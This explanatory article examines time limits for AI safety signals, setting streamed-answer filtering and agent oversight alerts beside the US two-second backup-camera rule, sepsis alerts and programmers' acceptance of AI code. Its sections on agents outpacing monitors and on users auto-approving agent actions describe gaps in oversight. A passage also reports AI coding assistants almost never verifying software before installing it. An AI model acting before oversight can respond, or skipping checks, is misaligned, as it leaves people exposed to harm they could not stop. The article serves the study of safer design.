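# Time limits for AI warnings, refusals and oversight signals

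## What is a time limit for a safety signal?

A time limit for a safety signal is the longest delay that a rule or technical specification allows before a warning, refusal or request for human review reaches the person who needs it. Regulators already set such limits for physical products, including cars. Signals from AI systems that answer questions, give advice or take actions on a computer can also arrive too late.

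Suppose a parent asks a chat assistant how much fever medicine to give a two-year-old. The answer appears word by word, with the dose near the top. A few seconds after it finishes, a note appears below saying that the dose is for an older child and should not be used. The note is correct and clear, and it comes in time for a parent who is still reading. But a parent who already had the bottle open and the syringe in hand may have given the dose and put the phone down before the note appeared.

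The case is invented, but its details are realistic. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, note that parents increasingly turn to chatbots for child health information, and that the advice can influence their decisions. In *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, a test with Thai questions about medicines, all three chatbots did poorly on medicines for children, although each category had only four questions. Results were much better in *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, which reports a mean accuracy of 92.7% for Copilot and 97.6% for Gemini on patients' questions about 20 cancer drugs. When most answers are sound, a warning on every answer would usually be unnecessary, so some check has to identify the bad ones, and that takes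 time.

### The basic terms

A *safety signal* is any output meant to change what a person does next. A close parallel is the alarm in the process industries, which the Energy Institute's *Human factors briefing note no. 2* (2011) defines as a signal to an operator of a problem requiring "attention and response". One kind of safety signal is a warning, such as the note under the dose. A *refusal signal* is an AI system's notice that it will not start or continue an answer or action. An *oversight signal* is an alert or approval request that an AI system, or a monitor watching it, sends to a responsible human.

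*Latency* is the time from a defined *start event* to the moment the person can perceive the signal. A filter may reach its verdict in a fifth of a second, but latency also includes the time until the screen changes. The start is easier to manipulate than the end. Suppose a parent asks about a child's dose at zero seconds, the dose appears at two, the answer ends at seven and the safety note appears at ten. The latency is ten seconds from the question, eight from the dose and three from the end of the answer. A supplier who wants a flattering figure will report three seconds. For the child's safety, the relevant figure is eight, because the parent could act on the dose as soon as it appeared. The US standard for backup cameras, eCFR's *Standard No. 111; Rear visibility*, avoids this ambiguity by starting the clock when the driver puts the vehicle in reverse, which anyone can observe.

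*Act time* runs from the same start event to the moment the person takes the step that the signal was meant to inform. Here that step is giving the medicine, not finishing the answer. The *exposed share* is the fraction of cases in which the person acts before the signal appears:

exposed share = P(act time < latency)

It is a probability because latency and act time both vary from case to case, and averages can mislead. If half of all parents act after five seconds and the other half after sixty, the mean act time is 32.5 seconds. A latency of eight seconds is well below that mean but still too long for half of the parents.

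The *time limit* is the longest latency that a rule or specification allows. If every signal meets the limit, the exposed share is at most the fraction of people who act before the limit. A regulator can therefore put an upper bound on the exposed share without knowing each product's exact latency, if someone has measured how fast people act.

### How the answer and the check are produced

A language model generates text one *token* at a time. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Streaming* means showing these tokens while the model is still producing the rest. In a sample in Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the reply to "What is color?" arrives as "Color", then "is", then "a", each in its own message. The alternative is to generate the whole output before sending it, which OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* describes as the default for developers who use OpenAI's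 models. Streaming lets users start reading a long answer sooner, but they can also act on it before it is complete.

The check usually comes from a *classifier*, a program (often itself a model) that sorts text or images into categories. In its moderation guide, OpenAI describes a classifier that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, plus an overall flag. The categories include harassment, self-harm and violence, but none covers a wrong dose, so the parent's assistant would need a different check.

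Any classifier makes two kinds of error. A *miss* is a harmful case that gets no signal, and a *false alarm* is a harmless case that gets one. OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger the flag if its text discusses harmful content, which would be a false alarm.

The earlier a classifier judges an answer, the less text it has to work with. *Partial detection* means judging an answer as harmful or safe from its first part, before it is complete. OpenAI cautions that partial answers may be harder to evaluate, and its moderation scores for a streamed answer arrive only once the full output is available. If an application streams answers and relies on those scores, a harmful sentence near the start of a long answer stays visible while the rest is generated.

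An *AI agent* can act as well as answer. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays that report's description of agents as systems that can plan, reason and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks. An agent may delete a file, send an email or make a payment, and some of these actions cannot be undone.

### Three situations

The parent is a *user* acting on an answer. Only the parent's own pace delays the step after the answer, so the act time depends on how people read, how much they trust the assistant and how urgent the matter feels.

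An *approver* decides whether an AI system may take an action it has proposed. For example, a coding agent asks for permission to run a command that deletes a folder, and a person presses approve or reject. A warning that the folder holds the only copy of some records has to appear before the person presses either button. The agent waits for an answer, so there is no outside deadline, but the person may answer quickly or may have set the software to approve actions automatically. According to Anthropic's summary of a study of its coding agent Claude Code, reposted by CFA UK, roughly 20% of new users' sessions run with full automatic approval, and the share rises to over 40% as users gain experience. In those sessions, the approval is given before any warning appears, so a warning addressed to the approver can't inform the decision.

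Such a user has become an *overseer*, someone who lets the agent work and must step in before it completes a harmful step. According to the same summary, experienced users also interrupt more often, so users who stop approving each action may still be watching. But the agent's speed now sets the deadline, and in the formula, the time at which the agent completes the step replaces act time. An alert that arrives a second after a payment has gone through is of little use, however quickly the overseer reacts.

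Some oversight signals come from the agent itself. Anthropic measures how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user, and on the most complex tasks it stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as humans interrupt it. The person has time to respond to a question because the agent has stopped, but if a monitor raises an alert while the agent keeps working, the person has only as long as the agent's next step takes. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists "Interruptibility" and "Human Oversight" as separate principles in its companion report on agents, possibly because being able to stop an agent is different from knowing when to stop it.

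### Time to notice and understand

A signal can appear without informing anyone. Researchers on warnings often use a model by Wogalter and colleagues, summarised in *Eye movements and brain oscillations to symbolic safety signs with different comprehensibility*, in which risk information passes from a source through a channel to a receiver. A bottleneck at any stage, including attention, can keep the information from changing behaviour. *Visual attention predicts risky supplement decisions in recreational fitness* notes that a warning is likely to inform a decision only if the person looks at it, and suggests brief on-screen pauses as one way to make that more likely. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of how people respond when robots fail, reports that a sudden change on a display draws attention quickly but briefly, and that long exposure to a warning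 can stop it from attracting attention later. The note about the dose may work if the parent is still watching the screen, but it does nothing if the phone is lying face down on the kitchen counter.

In *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, Akintoye and Harrow (2016) divide a chemical plant operator's response to an alarm into four stages, "Detect-Understand-Decide-Act". They compare the time these stages need with the *process safety time*, which for an alarm they take as the interval between the alarm and the hazardous event. They estimate this interval by dividing the difference between the alarm setting and the danger point by the rate at which the temperature, pressure or level is changing, then check the estimate in a simulation. The industry guidance they follow recommends giving operators at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond if a safety alarm is to count as a layer of protection.

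Akintoye and Harrow applied the method to a distillation column and its associated equipment. They simulated an overheating compressor outlet (alarm at 80°C, design limit 120°C), a rise in column pressure and a fall in liquid level. All three left far less time than the minimum, so Akintoye and Harrow concluded that the alarms were not effective as protective layers, even though they would have sounded.

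Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) likewise states in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that operators should have enough time to carry out their response before the condition escalates. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* counts the operator's response, and the equipment that puts it into effect, as parts of the alarm function.

A parent reading a chat window needs less than the half-hour allowed for a plant operator, because the operator has to diagnose a fault, while the parent only has to read one line and put the syringe down. But the time the parent needs should still be counted. Under the formula above, a correction that appears half a second before the parent gives the medicine counts as being in time, even though it is useless in practice. The exposed share therefore understates how many people the signal fails to protect, and a careful specification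 would add a margin for noticing and understanding.

### Informing and holding

The signals described so far provide information after an answer or action has begun, so they may arrive too late. A *hold* is a design that withholds the answer or blocks the action until the check has finished.

Microsoft offers developers both designs for the same models. By default, its service holds back each stretch of text until it passes the filter, so the answer arrives in checked chunks. In the asynchronous mode, text appears token by token as the model generates it, and the filter runs behind it. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage and recommends that developers build a way to remove text users have already seen. A thousand characters is about 170 words of English, much longer than a dosing instruction. Because the guarantee is in characters, the delay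 in seconds depends on how fast the model generates text. A thousand characters take five seconds at 200 characters a second and twenty seconds at 50. When Microsoft (2023) announced the mode, only customers it had approved could use it, because some harmful text might reach users before the signal. Its documentation now lists all customers as eligible.

Amazon's cloud division has chosen a similar default. In AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the standard mode scans each chunk before release, which adds some latency. OpenAI's *How to use the moderation API* describes a faster arrangement, in which the check runs alongside the model and the user gets a placeholder if it triggers. The user then waits for the slower of the two processes instead of for both in turn. The same classifier can produce a hold or a late warning. OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores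 as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic block, but also to review them before showing the output or taking further action. The output is held only if the developer follows the second piece of advice.

A complete hold brings the exposed share to zero for the harmful cases that the check catches, since nobody can act on an answer that has not appeared. Harmful cases that the check misses still get through. Everyone has to wait, including the large majority whose answers were fine. For an agent, the equivalent is a command that cannot run until the check has finished. A time limit on a hold therefore serves a different purpose, which is to cap how long people wait for the answer or the action.

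### What sets the limit

How long a limit should be depends on what systems can reliably achieve, how many people act before the signal arrives, and whether the limit would rule out better designs or entrench worse ones. All three factors appear in the Federal Register (2014) reasoning for the US requirement that a backup camera's image appear within two seconds.

A limit short enough to make warnings timely can rule out more accurate checks. Suppose a regulator requires dose corrections within two seconds because parents may already be holding the syringe. A classifier that judges the first line of the answer can meet that limit, probably with more misses and false alarms. A check that looks up the dose in a drug reference might be far more accurate but take ten seconds, and the rule would forbid it for being too slow. If the regulator allows thirty seconds instead, both designs are legal,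 but many parents may have acted by then, and a supplier whose check takes twenty-five seconds has no legal reason to make it faster. Either limit can produce *lock-in*, in which a rule makes a weaker design persist by excluding better ones or removing the reason to improve.

To meet a time limit, a check has to finish within it reliably. A check that usually takes one second but takes ten seconds in one case out of twenty does not meet a two-second limit, even though its average is under two seconds. The slow cases may also be the hard, ambiguous ones, where a warning is most useful.

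## Why must a backup camera image appear within two seconds?

The US limit on backup camera delay comes from a law about backover crashes, in which a reversing vehicle hits someone outside it. The Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act of 2007 required the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that sets US vehicle safety standards, to widen drivers' view behind them. In the resulting rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014), the agency estimated that backover crashes kill 267 people and injure about 15,000 in an average year. Children under five make up 31% of the dead, and people aged 70 or older another 26%.

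Under the rule, new cars and light trucks must show the driver an area 10 feet wide and 20 feet long directly behind the vehicle, which in practice requires a camera and a screen. The agency expected these systems to prevent between 28% and 33% of the crashes they were meant to address, but that estimate depends on the driver having an image to look at. A driver who starts backing up before the image appears gets no help from the camera until it does, so the rule also limits the delay.

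### From 1.25 seconds to 2.0

The agency first asked for comments in 2009, when it suggested a limit of 1.25 seconds. General Motors and the mirror maker Gentex replied that their systems needed longer, partly because they check the quality of the image before showing it, and warned that the shorter limit might make the picture worse. Liquid crystal displays also need time to warm up. A dashboard screen may already be on for navigation, but a screen built into the rearview mirror usually comes on only when the driver selects reverse. The agency therefore raised the limit to 2.0 seconds in its formal proposal of 2010, adding that it knew of no reason to go higher.

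Safety groups thought this was too slow. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety wanted 1.0 second, plus a device to stop cars with slower displays from reversing until the image appeared. Consumers Union accepted 2.0 seconds, or less if the technology allowed, but wanted no extra time for systems that were still starting up. Brigade, an equipment supplier, also asked for 1.0 second, because drivers might not wait for a late image.

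Most carmakers objected that the limit was too short, mainly because of start-up. A camera system has to boot when the car starts, and a driver who selects reverse immediately may do so before it has finished. The trade association Global Automakers wanted the image timed only after the car had been running for at least 10 seconds. Volkswagen and another trade association, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, proposed a limit of 3.0 seconds, tested by selecting reverse between 4 and 20 seconds after the driver's door opened. The Alliance and Mercedes-Benz added that many existing systems could not meet 2.0 seconds and that redesigning them outside the normal model cycle would be expensive.

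The companies that made the equipment were generally more confident. Magna called the proposed limit "both technically and practically achievable", although Panasonic asked the agency to allow for start-up and for the drop in voltage while the engine cranks. Honda's newer systems would meet the 2.0-second limit, and it asked only for the requirement to start later.

### Why the agency stopped at two seconds

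The agency kept the 2.0-second limit in the final rule, although it agreed with the safety groups that the limit should be as strict as technology allowed. It pointed to a 2013 crash involving a BMW X5 with a camera, in which a slower image might have led to worse injuries for the pedestrian. It gave two reasons for not setting a lower limit, one about mirrors and one about drivers.

With the technology of the time, the agency did not think a display in the mirror could reliably power up and show the image in under 2.0 seconds. A shorter limit would have shut these displays out, and the agency thought the mirror might be a more natural place to look for some drivers and in some types of vehicle. (What later became of in-mirror displays matters for judging this choice, but the agency couldn't know it in 2014.)

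The agency said that mirror displays are slower because they start cold, but in the same paragraph it said that they may start up faster than dashboard displays. General Motors had made the second claim when the agency was adding cameras to its consumer rating programme, to support its request for a 2.5-second limit there. The agency rejected the request for lack of supporting reasons.

Measurements from the agency's own research suggest that both claims can be true at different moments. In *On-Road Study of Drivers' Use of Rearview Video Systems (ORSDURVS)*, Mazzae, Barickman and colleagues (2008) timed how long the image took to appear in three cars. In a 2007 Honda Odyssey with a dashboard screen, it took 6.44 seconds if the driver selected reverse just after starting the car, but only 0.81 seconds once the car had been running for a while. The researchers believed that Honda had programmed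 the system to load the navigation before the camera. So a dashboard screen may well show the image sooner than a mirror display that starts from off if the screen is already running, but may show it later if it is still loading maps.

The other two cars were quicker after a fresh start. A 2007 Cadillac Escalade took 1.81 seconds and a 2005 Infiniti FX35 took 0.45. So some camera systems could beat two seconds by a wide margin years before the rule, as Mazzae and colleagues noted. The limit was set at 2.0 seconds to keep a slower kind of display on the market, even though the industry could do better.

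The second reason was that about 95% of drivers take at least 1.0 second to start moving after selecting reverse. If the image appears within 2.0 seconds, nearly all drivers who wait for it will wait at most one extra second, which the agency considered reasonable.

### How many drivers move before the image appears

The 95% figure shows only how long patient drivers would have to wait. The exposed share, meaning the share of drivers who would move without the image, is the share who have moved by 2.0 seconds. The driver study contains enough data to estimate it.

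Mazzae and colleagues recruited 37 people aged 25 to 60 who had driven a 2007 Honda Odyssey as their main vehicle for at least six months. Twelve of the minivans had no backing aid, twelve had a camera, and thirteen had a camera and parking sensors. The researchers told the drivers that the study was about how people learn to use a new vehicle's features. With the drivers' consent, they fitted unobtrusive recording equipment and let them drive normally for four weeks. In about 38% of the 6,145 backing manoeuvres recorded, the researchers could measure the time between selecting reverse and moving.

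Half of these gaps were shorter than 2.09 seconds for drivers without a camera, 2.39 seconds for those with one, and 2.58 seconds for those with a camera and sensors. A quarter were shorter than 1.58, 1.69 and 1.73 seconds. In every group, then, the car was moving within two seconds in between a quarter and a half of manoeuvres. The table gives rough estimates for each proposed limit, using linear interpolation between the percentiles the researchers reported.

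| Limit | Who favoured it | Moved earlier: no aid | Moved earlier: camera | Moved earlier: camera and sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | Advocates, Brigade | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| 1.25 s | The agency in 2009 | 12% | 7% | 7% |
| 2.0 s | The final rule | 46% | 36% | 33% |
| 3.0 s | The Alliance, Volkswagen | 69% | 59% | 56% |

Increasing the delay from 1.25 to 2.0 seconds multiplies the exposed share by about four or five. Many drivers set off between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds after selecting reverse, so each extra tenth of a second in that range adds the most to the share. The agency chose a statistic taken at 1.0 second, just before the share starts to rise steeply.

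These estimates assume the image takes the full time allowed. A car that shows it in half a second would leave almost nobody exposed. The data come from only 37 people in one model of minivan, and some of them contributed far more manoeuvres than others. Nobody knows whether the 38% of manoeuvres that the researchers could time resemble the rest. A different sample might give 25% or 50% at two seconds, though 5% would be surprising.

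The agency answered that behaviour would change. The drivers in its data were used to reversing without a camera or thought of the camera as a convenience, and the agency expected that education and experience would teach them to wait. Magna also read the research as a sign that drivers with screens may wait for the picture. Drivers with cameras did wait a little longer in the study, but Mazzae and colleagues found "no direct evidence" that they were waiting for the image. The agency's expectation was therefore a plausible guess that no measurement supported.

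### How far the car gets

Moving early is dangerous only if the car gets far enough to hit someone. The agency had average backing speeds from its studies, such as 3.3 feet per second in one and 1.5 in another, but said it didn't know how quickly drivers accelerate. It therefore drew no conclusion about how far a car travels between the one-second and two-second marks.

A rough answer is possible. The average peak acceleration in the 2008 study was 0.09 g, or about 0.9 metres per second squared. For a car that starts from rest and holds that acceleration *a* for a time *t*,

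distance = ½ × *a* × *t*²

A driver who sets off at 1.0 second would cover about 45 centimetres before an image appeared at 2.0 seconds. One who sets off at 1.6 seconds, a more typical early start, would cover about 7 centimetres. With a limit of 3.0 seconds, the same driver could cover nearly 90 centimetres. Some people accelerate harder than this, and all drivers still have to look at the screen, understand it and brake. But the two-second limit looks better in this calculation than in the table, because most of the many drivers who move too soon don't get far. The carmakers' 3.0 seconds looks considerably worse, both in how many drivers move too soon and in how far they get.

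Drivers may also not look at an image that appears promptly. At the end of the four weeks, Mazzae and colleagues had each driver back out of a garage. Once the car had moved three feet, a life-size picture of a toddler appeared behind it, where only the camera could show it. All 12 drivers without a camera hit the picture, as did 7 of the 12 with a camera and 11 of the 13 with a camera and sensors. The camera image's delay was longest in this test, because the drivers had just started the car.

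The researchers then used each driver's glances to estimate what a faster image would have changed. Of the 25 drivers with cameras, 18 crashed. They estimated that 16 would still have crashed with a delay of less than one second, 13 if the image had been on the screen from the beginning, and 11 with both changes. Two of the drivers who crashed after a sensor warning had looked at the screen more than once and found no image yet, so the delay did matter for some. But several others never looked, or looked only once, at the start. In everyday driving, people with cameras glanced at the screen in only about 65% of manoeuvres, and a shorter limit can't help in the other 35%.

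### The test behind the limit

A two-second limit means little unless the rule also specifies the state of the car beforehand. The Odyssey would pass easily with a warm engine but fail badly just after starting. The 2010 proposal applied the limit whatever state the vehicle was in. In the final rule, the agency accepted that this ignored the few seconds drivers normally spend getting ready, and it gave the system some time to start up before the two seconds began.

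The current test, as set out in the eCFR, begins with every part of the camera system powered off and the inside of the car between 15 and 25 °C. The tester opens the driver's door, closes it, starts the car and selects reverse between 4.0 and 6.0 seconds after opening the door. The image must appear within 2.0 seconds of selecting reverse. A manufacturer that starts booting the system when the door opens therefore has between six and eight seconds. One that waits for the ignition has less time. The agency refused to start the test at ignition because that would have let the image appear later in real use.

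The lower figure of 4.0 seconds comes from recordings of people driving normally. In about 90% of cases, drivers took at least 4.25 seconds from opening the door to selecting reverse. The agency conceded in a footnote that this figure is slightly uncertain because some recordings may have started earlier, when the driver unlocked the car or pressed the key fob. If so, those drivers took less time after opening the door than recorded, and more than a tenth of drivers took less than 4.25 seconds. The agency argued that this would matter only for people close to the threshold.

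Carmakers also wanted a maximum warm-up time, because cars left idle switch their electronics off again. General Motors suggested 60 seconds and Ford suggested 5. The agency settled on 6.0 seconds, which keeps the test close to how a hurried driver behaves. It rejected warm-ups of 10 or 20 seconds because it saw no reason to expect drivers to wait that long.

The temperature range has a more practical origin. Manufacturers pointed out that response times vary with temperature, and test laboratories can easily provide 15 to 25 °C. People also reverse in freezing weather, but a display that takes four seconds in the cold can still pass. So can one that responds too slowly when a driver gets in and selects reverse after three seconds.

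The definition of the start event has another gap. The two seconds run from the start of a "backing event", which begins when the driver selects reverse. The event ends only once the car has moved forward at 10 mph, for 10 metres or for 10 seconds, depending on which the manufacturer has chosen. A driver shuffling into a tight parking space may select reverse three times within one event. Taken literally, the limit applies only to the first. This probably matters little, since a system that has just shown the image is already running, but a rule for a less predictable product would need a more careful definition.

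The agency also gave manufacturers time to comply. The requirement to show the area behind the car applied to at least 10% of each large manufacturer's production from May 2016 and 40% from May 2017. The response time requirement did not apply until May 1, 2018, when every new vehicle had to meet the whole standard. This was roughly what Honda had asked for. It let companies fix slow systems when they were redesigning a model anyway, but it also meant that new cars could legally show the image late for four more years.

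### Why the car may still reverse without an image

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety had proposed an interlock that would stop the car from reversing until the image was on the screen. This automotive equivalent of a hold would bring the exposed share to zero however impatient the driver was, making most of this arithmetic unnecessary.

The agency worried at first that an interlock would annoy people, and asked for comments. Magna agreed that drivers would dislike losing direct control. It added that waiting could cause a crash if, for example, a driver stopped at a red light had to back up quickly because the car in front had started to reverse. The Alliance raised three-point turns in traffic, where a car that couldn't move would be stuck across the road. It also said it knew of no practical way to build an interlock without a risk of sudden acceleration, because the car would no longer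 respond directly to the driver. A driver who presses the pedal and gets no response might press harder, and the car could then lurch when the interlock releases.

In the final rule, the agency declined to require an interlock. It said it could not weigh the costs, benefits and new risks without more research, and it didn't want to create hazards by accident. It did not claim to have shown that interlocks were dangerous.

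This was a reasonable decision, but the objections are weaker for a fast system than for a slow one. In a car that meets the limit, an interlock would hold the driver for two seconds at most, and the median driver in the 2008 study took slightly longer than that to start moving anyway. Most people would rarely notice it. The emergencies that Magna and the Alliance described are rare, and in many of them the car would have been running for some time, so the image should appear quickly. An interlock would be a more serious problem on a faulty system, because a car that couldn't show the image also couldn't back out of danger. An interlock also wouldn't make drivers look at the screen.

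The agency was also less worried about annoying drivers when it set the limit. It expected drivers to learn on their own to wait up to a second for the image, but declined to force them to. An interlock adds little if drivers do learn to wait, but if they don't, the agency's second reason for choosing two seconds is much weaker.

### Two recalls, and whether the test would have caught them

Since 2018, a car whose backup camera image appears too late has violated a federal standard, and the manufacturer must recall it. Two Tesla recalls show how this works for systems that run on software.

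The first concerned the Cybertruck, whose computer sometimes hadn't finished shutting down when it received the command to start again, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-718* (2024). If the driver selected reverse before the computer had shut down and restarted, the screen could stay blank for up to 6 to 8 seconds. The average backing manoeuvre in the 2008 study lasted 10 seconds, so the driver might complete most of it without an image. The recall covered all 27,185 vehicles with the software, and Tesla estimated that 1% of them had the defect. Tesla knew of 45 warranty claims and four field reports that might be related, but no collisions.

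Tesla found the problem in an internal compliance audit on September 12, 2024, decided on a recall a week later, and began sending a software fix to the vehicles around then. Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V718* (2026) shows that all but eight of the vehicles had the fix by April 29, 2026.

The official test would probably not have exposed this fault. NHTSA's *Laboratory Test Procedure for FMVSS 111 Rear Visibility* (2018), which laboratories follow when they test cars for the government, requires every component of the camera system to be in its "lowest power resting state" before the door opens. The laboratory is supposed to ask the manufacturer what that state is. A Cybertruck that is still shutting down hasn't reached it, so a careful tester would wait until the shutdown was complete, when the conditions for the fault would no longer exist.

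A tester who rushed between the procedure's three repeats might have found the fault by starting a run while the computer was still shutting down. Even so, NHTSA supplies only one vehicle for each test, and if the defect really affected 1% of Cybertrucks, that vehicle most likely would not have had it. NHTSA warns manufacturers that passing its laboratory tests does not guarantee that a vehicle complies. Tesla evidently looked beyond those tests, and it reported the fault as a violation of the standard even though the standard's own test starts with the system powered off.

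The fault arises in an ordinary situation, when a driver parks, gets out, remembers something, gets back in and reverses. The test covers a driver in a moderate hurry and a car that has been off for a while, but not one that was switched off a moment ago.

The second recall, in May 2026, was larger. It covered 218,868 Tesla Model 3, Model Y, Model S and Model X cars whose camera image could appear late. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026) gives production dates from November 2017 to January 2024. NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall (2026) links the fault to software version 2026.8.6, so the cars seem to have left the factory without the problem and acquired it through an update, in some cases many years later. Fox Business' *Tesla recalls more than 218K vehicles over rearview image issue* reports 27 warranty claims and two field reports that may be connected, and no known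 collisions. More than 99.92% of the cars had already loaded the corrected version, 2026.8.6.1.

The fault came with a later software update, so no test at the time of manufacture could have found it. Testing an updated car before the update reached customers might have found it, if the delay also occurs when the system starts from its resting state.

The two recalls are weak evidence about whether two seconds is the right limit. Backover crashes are rare compared with the number of times people reverse, and the 2008 study recorded more than 6,000 manoeuvres without a serious collision. Even if a late image makes each manoeuvre somewhat more dangerous, one would expect a short-lived fault to lead to a few dozen complaints and no known injuries. Because the limit is a clear standard, Tesla only had to show that the image took longer than two seconds before it recalled the cars, not that anyone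 was hurt.

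## How soon do people act on what an AI system shows them?

The two-second rule for backup cameras drew on recordings of how soon drivers start moving. The nearest equivalent for someone acting on an AI system's answer is reading speed, but it gives only the earliest that a careful reader could act, because a person who reads every word can't act on an instruction before reaching it. Evidence of when people do act comes from hospitals, programming and social media, where researchers have recorded whether the action or the signal came first.

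### Reading speed against writing speed

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so this is roughly 5 tokens a second. If a model writes 80 tokens a second, token 200 appears after 2.5 seconds, but someone who reads steadily from the moment the first word appears reaches it after about 38 seconds. This leaves around 35 seconds to show a warning about that passage before the reader gets to it.

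If a person reads *r* tokens a second and the model writes *w*, the slack for token number *n* is

slack = *n* × (1/*r* − 1/*w*)

The slack grows with *n*, so it is shortest at the start of the answer. For token 20 it is only 3.5 seconds. Suppose the answer has 400 tokens and a classifier needs one second to judge it once it is complete. The warning appears after six seconds, when the reader has covered about 24 words. That is in time for a harmful instruction further down, but too late for one in the opening sentence. An assistant that gives the dose before the explanation therefore leaves the least time to warn the reader about the dose, which is the part that matters most.

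Microsoft's guarantee of a signal within about 1,000 characters looks better when compared with reading speed. At 80 tokens a second, those characters take just under three seconds to appear. A steady reader gets through about 11 words in that time, so the signal would arrive before they read any further.

The speed of 80 tokens a second is an assumption, and a slower model leaves less slack. *Streaming, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes generation speed as the same order of magnitude as reading speed. At 10 tokens a second, the slack for token 200 falls to about 18 seconds. At 5 tokens a second, there is no slack because the reader is waiting for each word.

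Some providers have slowed the display on purpose. *Andes* (2024) argues that delivering text faster than the user can take it in does not improve the experience, and *Eloquent* (2024) reports that both Andes and Google's Bard chatbot held text in a buffer on the user's device and released it at reading speed. Users then read text as soon as it appears, which leaves no time for a check between display and reading, but a check can run while the text is in the buffer, provided the software can still remove text from it.

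A bigger problem is that many people don't read every word. A parent looking for a dose may scan the screen for a number followed by "ml". If the parent spots it one second after it appears, the slack is one second, even if the number is at token 200. Copying also shortens the slack. *Streaming, Fast and Slow* notes that users may wait for the full output when a model writes code. A 400-token script is complete after five seconds, and a user who copies it one second later acts more than a minute before a steady reader would finish.

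When a program consumes the output, nobody reads it. The program can run a command within milliseconds of receiving it, and may ignore any warning its developers didn't build it to look for. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested whether trust signals on research software led AI coding assistants to verify it. The assistants took some step to verify the software in 8 of 1,344 trials with a signal and in none of 384 without one. Seven of the eight came from a single software project. A faster warning makes no difference in these cases unless something forces the program to stop.

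It is hard to measure how soon human readers act. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of ten developers using a coding agent, notes that screen recordings show what people do with the mouse and windows but not what they are reading. A person can read without touching anything, or leave a pane open while looking elsewhere. Eye tracking would help with this, but a screen recording would still not show a parent picking up a syringe. None of these works timed the interval that matters in the medicine example, from the dose appearing on the screen to the child receiving it.

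### Hospital alerts that follow the doctor

Hospitals record when an alert fires and when a doctor orders treatment, so researchers can see which came first. Many US hospitals use a model from the medical records company Epic to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which early treatment saves lives. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 20 minutes. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of 6 or more out of 100 triggered an alert.

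In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) analysed 77,582 stays at that hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They measured how well the model identified these patients using only the scores from before a given moment, such as when the patient first met the formal definition of sepsis, or when staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Such an order suggests that someone already suspected sepsis.

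| Scores counted | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 79% | 16% | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the definition | 38% | 8% | 0.62 |
| Before the definition and before any such order | 20% | 5% | 0.47 |

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The model looks good when evaluated on all its scores, but useless when evaluated only on those that could have given the doctor new information.

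These figures also give a rough exposed share. The model eventually flagged 79% of the sepsis patients but flagged only 20% in time, about a quarter of those it flagged. For the other three-quarters, the alert came after staff had placed an order or the patient had met the definition of sepsis.

A faster computer would not have fixed this. The model's inputs include antibiotics, and Kamran and colleagues suspect that it relied on doctors' orders. To the extent that it did, the alert resulted from the action it was meant to prompt. Early sepsis is also harder to recognise because the record contains less information. Kamran and colleagues built a simpler model that did not use doctors' orders, and its AUROC still fell from 0.60 before the definition was met to 0.51 before any order.

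Some late alerts may still have been useful. A doctor who orders a lactate test may only be wondering about sepsis, and an alert at that point could lead to earlier antibiotics. But when Kamran and colleagues used only orders for antibiotics and fluids as the cut-off, the AUROC was still 0.55.

The study covers one hospital and scores that are at least five years old. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson replied that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and reported benefits for patients. Both findings could be true, because the exposed share depends on the doctors as well as the model. A hospital whose staff are slower to suspect sepsis would get more of its alerts in time.

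Further research suggests that such models may be trained to predict the wrong moment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition of sepsis that many models are trained to predict. Even a correct warning six hours before that point would come an hour after the average recommended start of treatment.

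Seven hours is probably too high for ordinary practice, since clinicians answering a survey about sepsis may suspect it sooner than they would on a busy ward. At Michigan, where Kamran and colleagues used a different definition of sepsis, the median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before the patient met it. Either way, a developer who measures warning time back from the diagnosis will overstate how early the alert is.

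### Programmers who accept first and check later

Programmers may accept code from an AI assistant before deciding whether it is any good. In 2022, GitHub's assistant Copilot suggested code in grey text, and the programmer pressed a key to accept it. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) gave 21 programmers a coding task that took about 12 minutes on average. The programmers then watched a recording of their session and labelled what they had been doing at each point.

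One of the labels was "deferring thought", which meant accepting a suggestion without fully verifying it and planning to verify it later. The programmers used it 61 times, or about once for every six suggestions they accepted. Some deferred because they wanted to see the code with syntax highlighting, and others because they wanted to see where a series of one-line suggestions was going before judging any of them. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked first.

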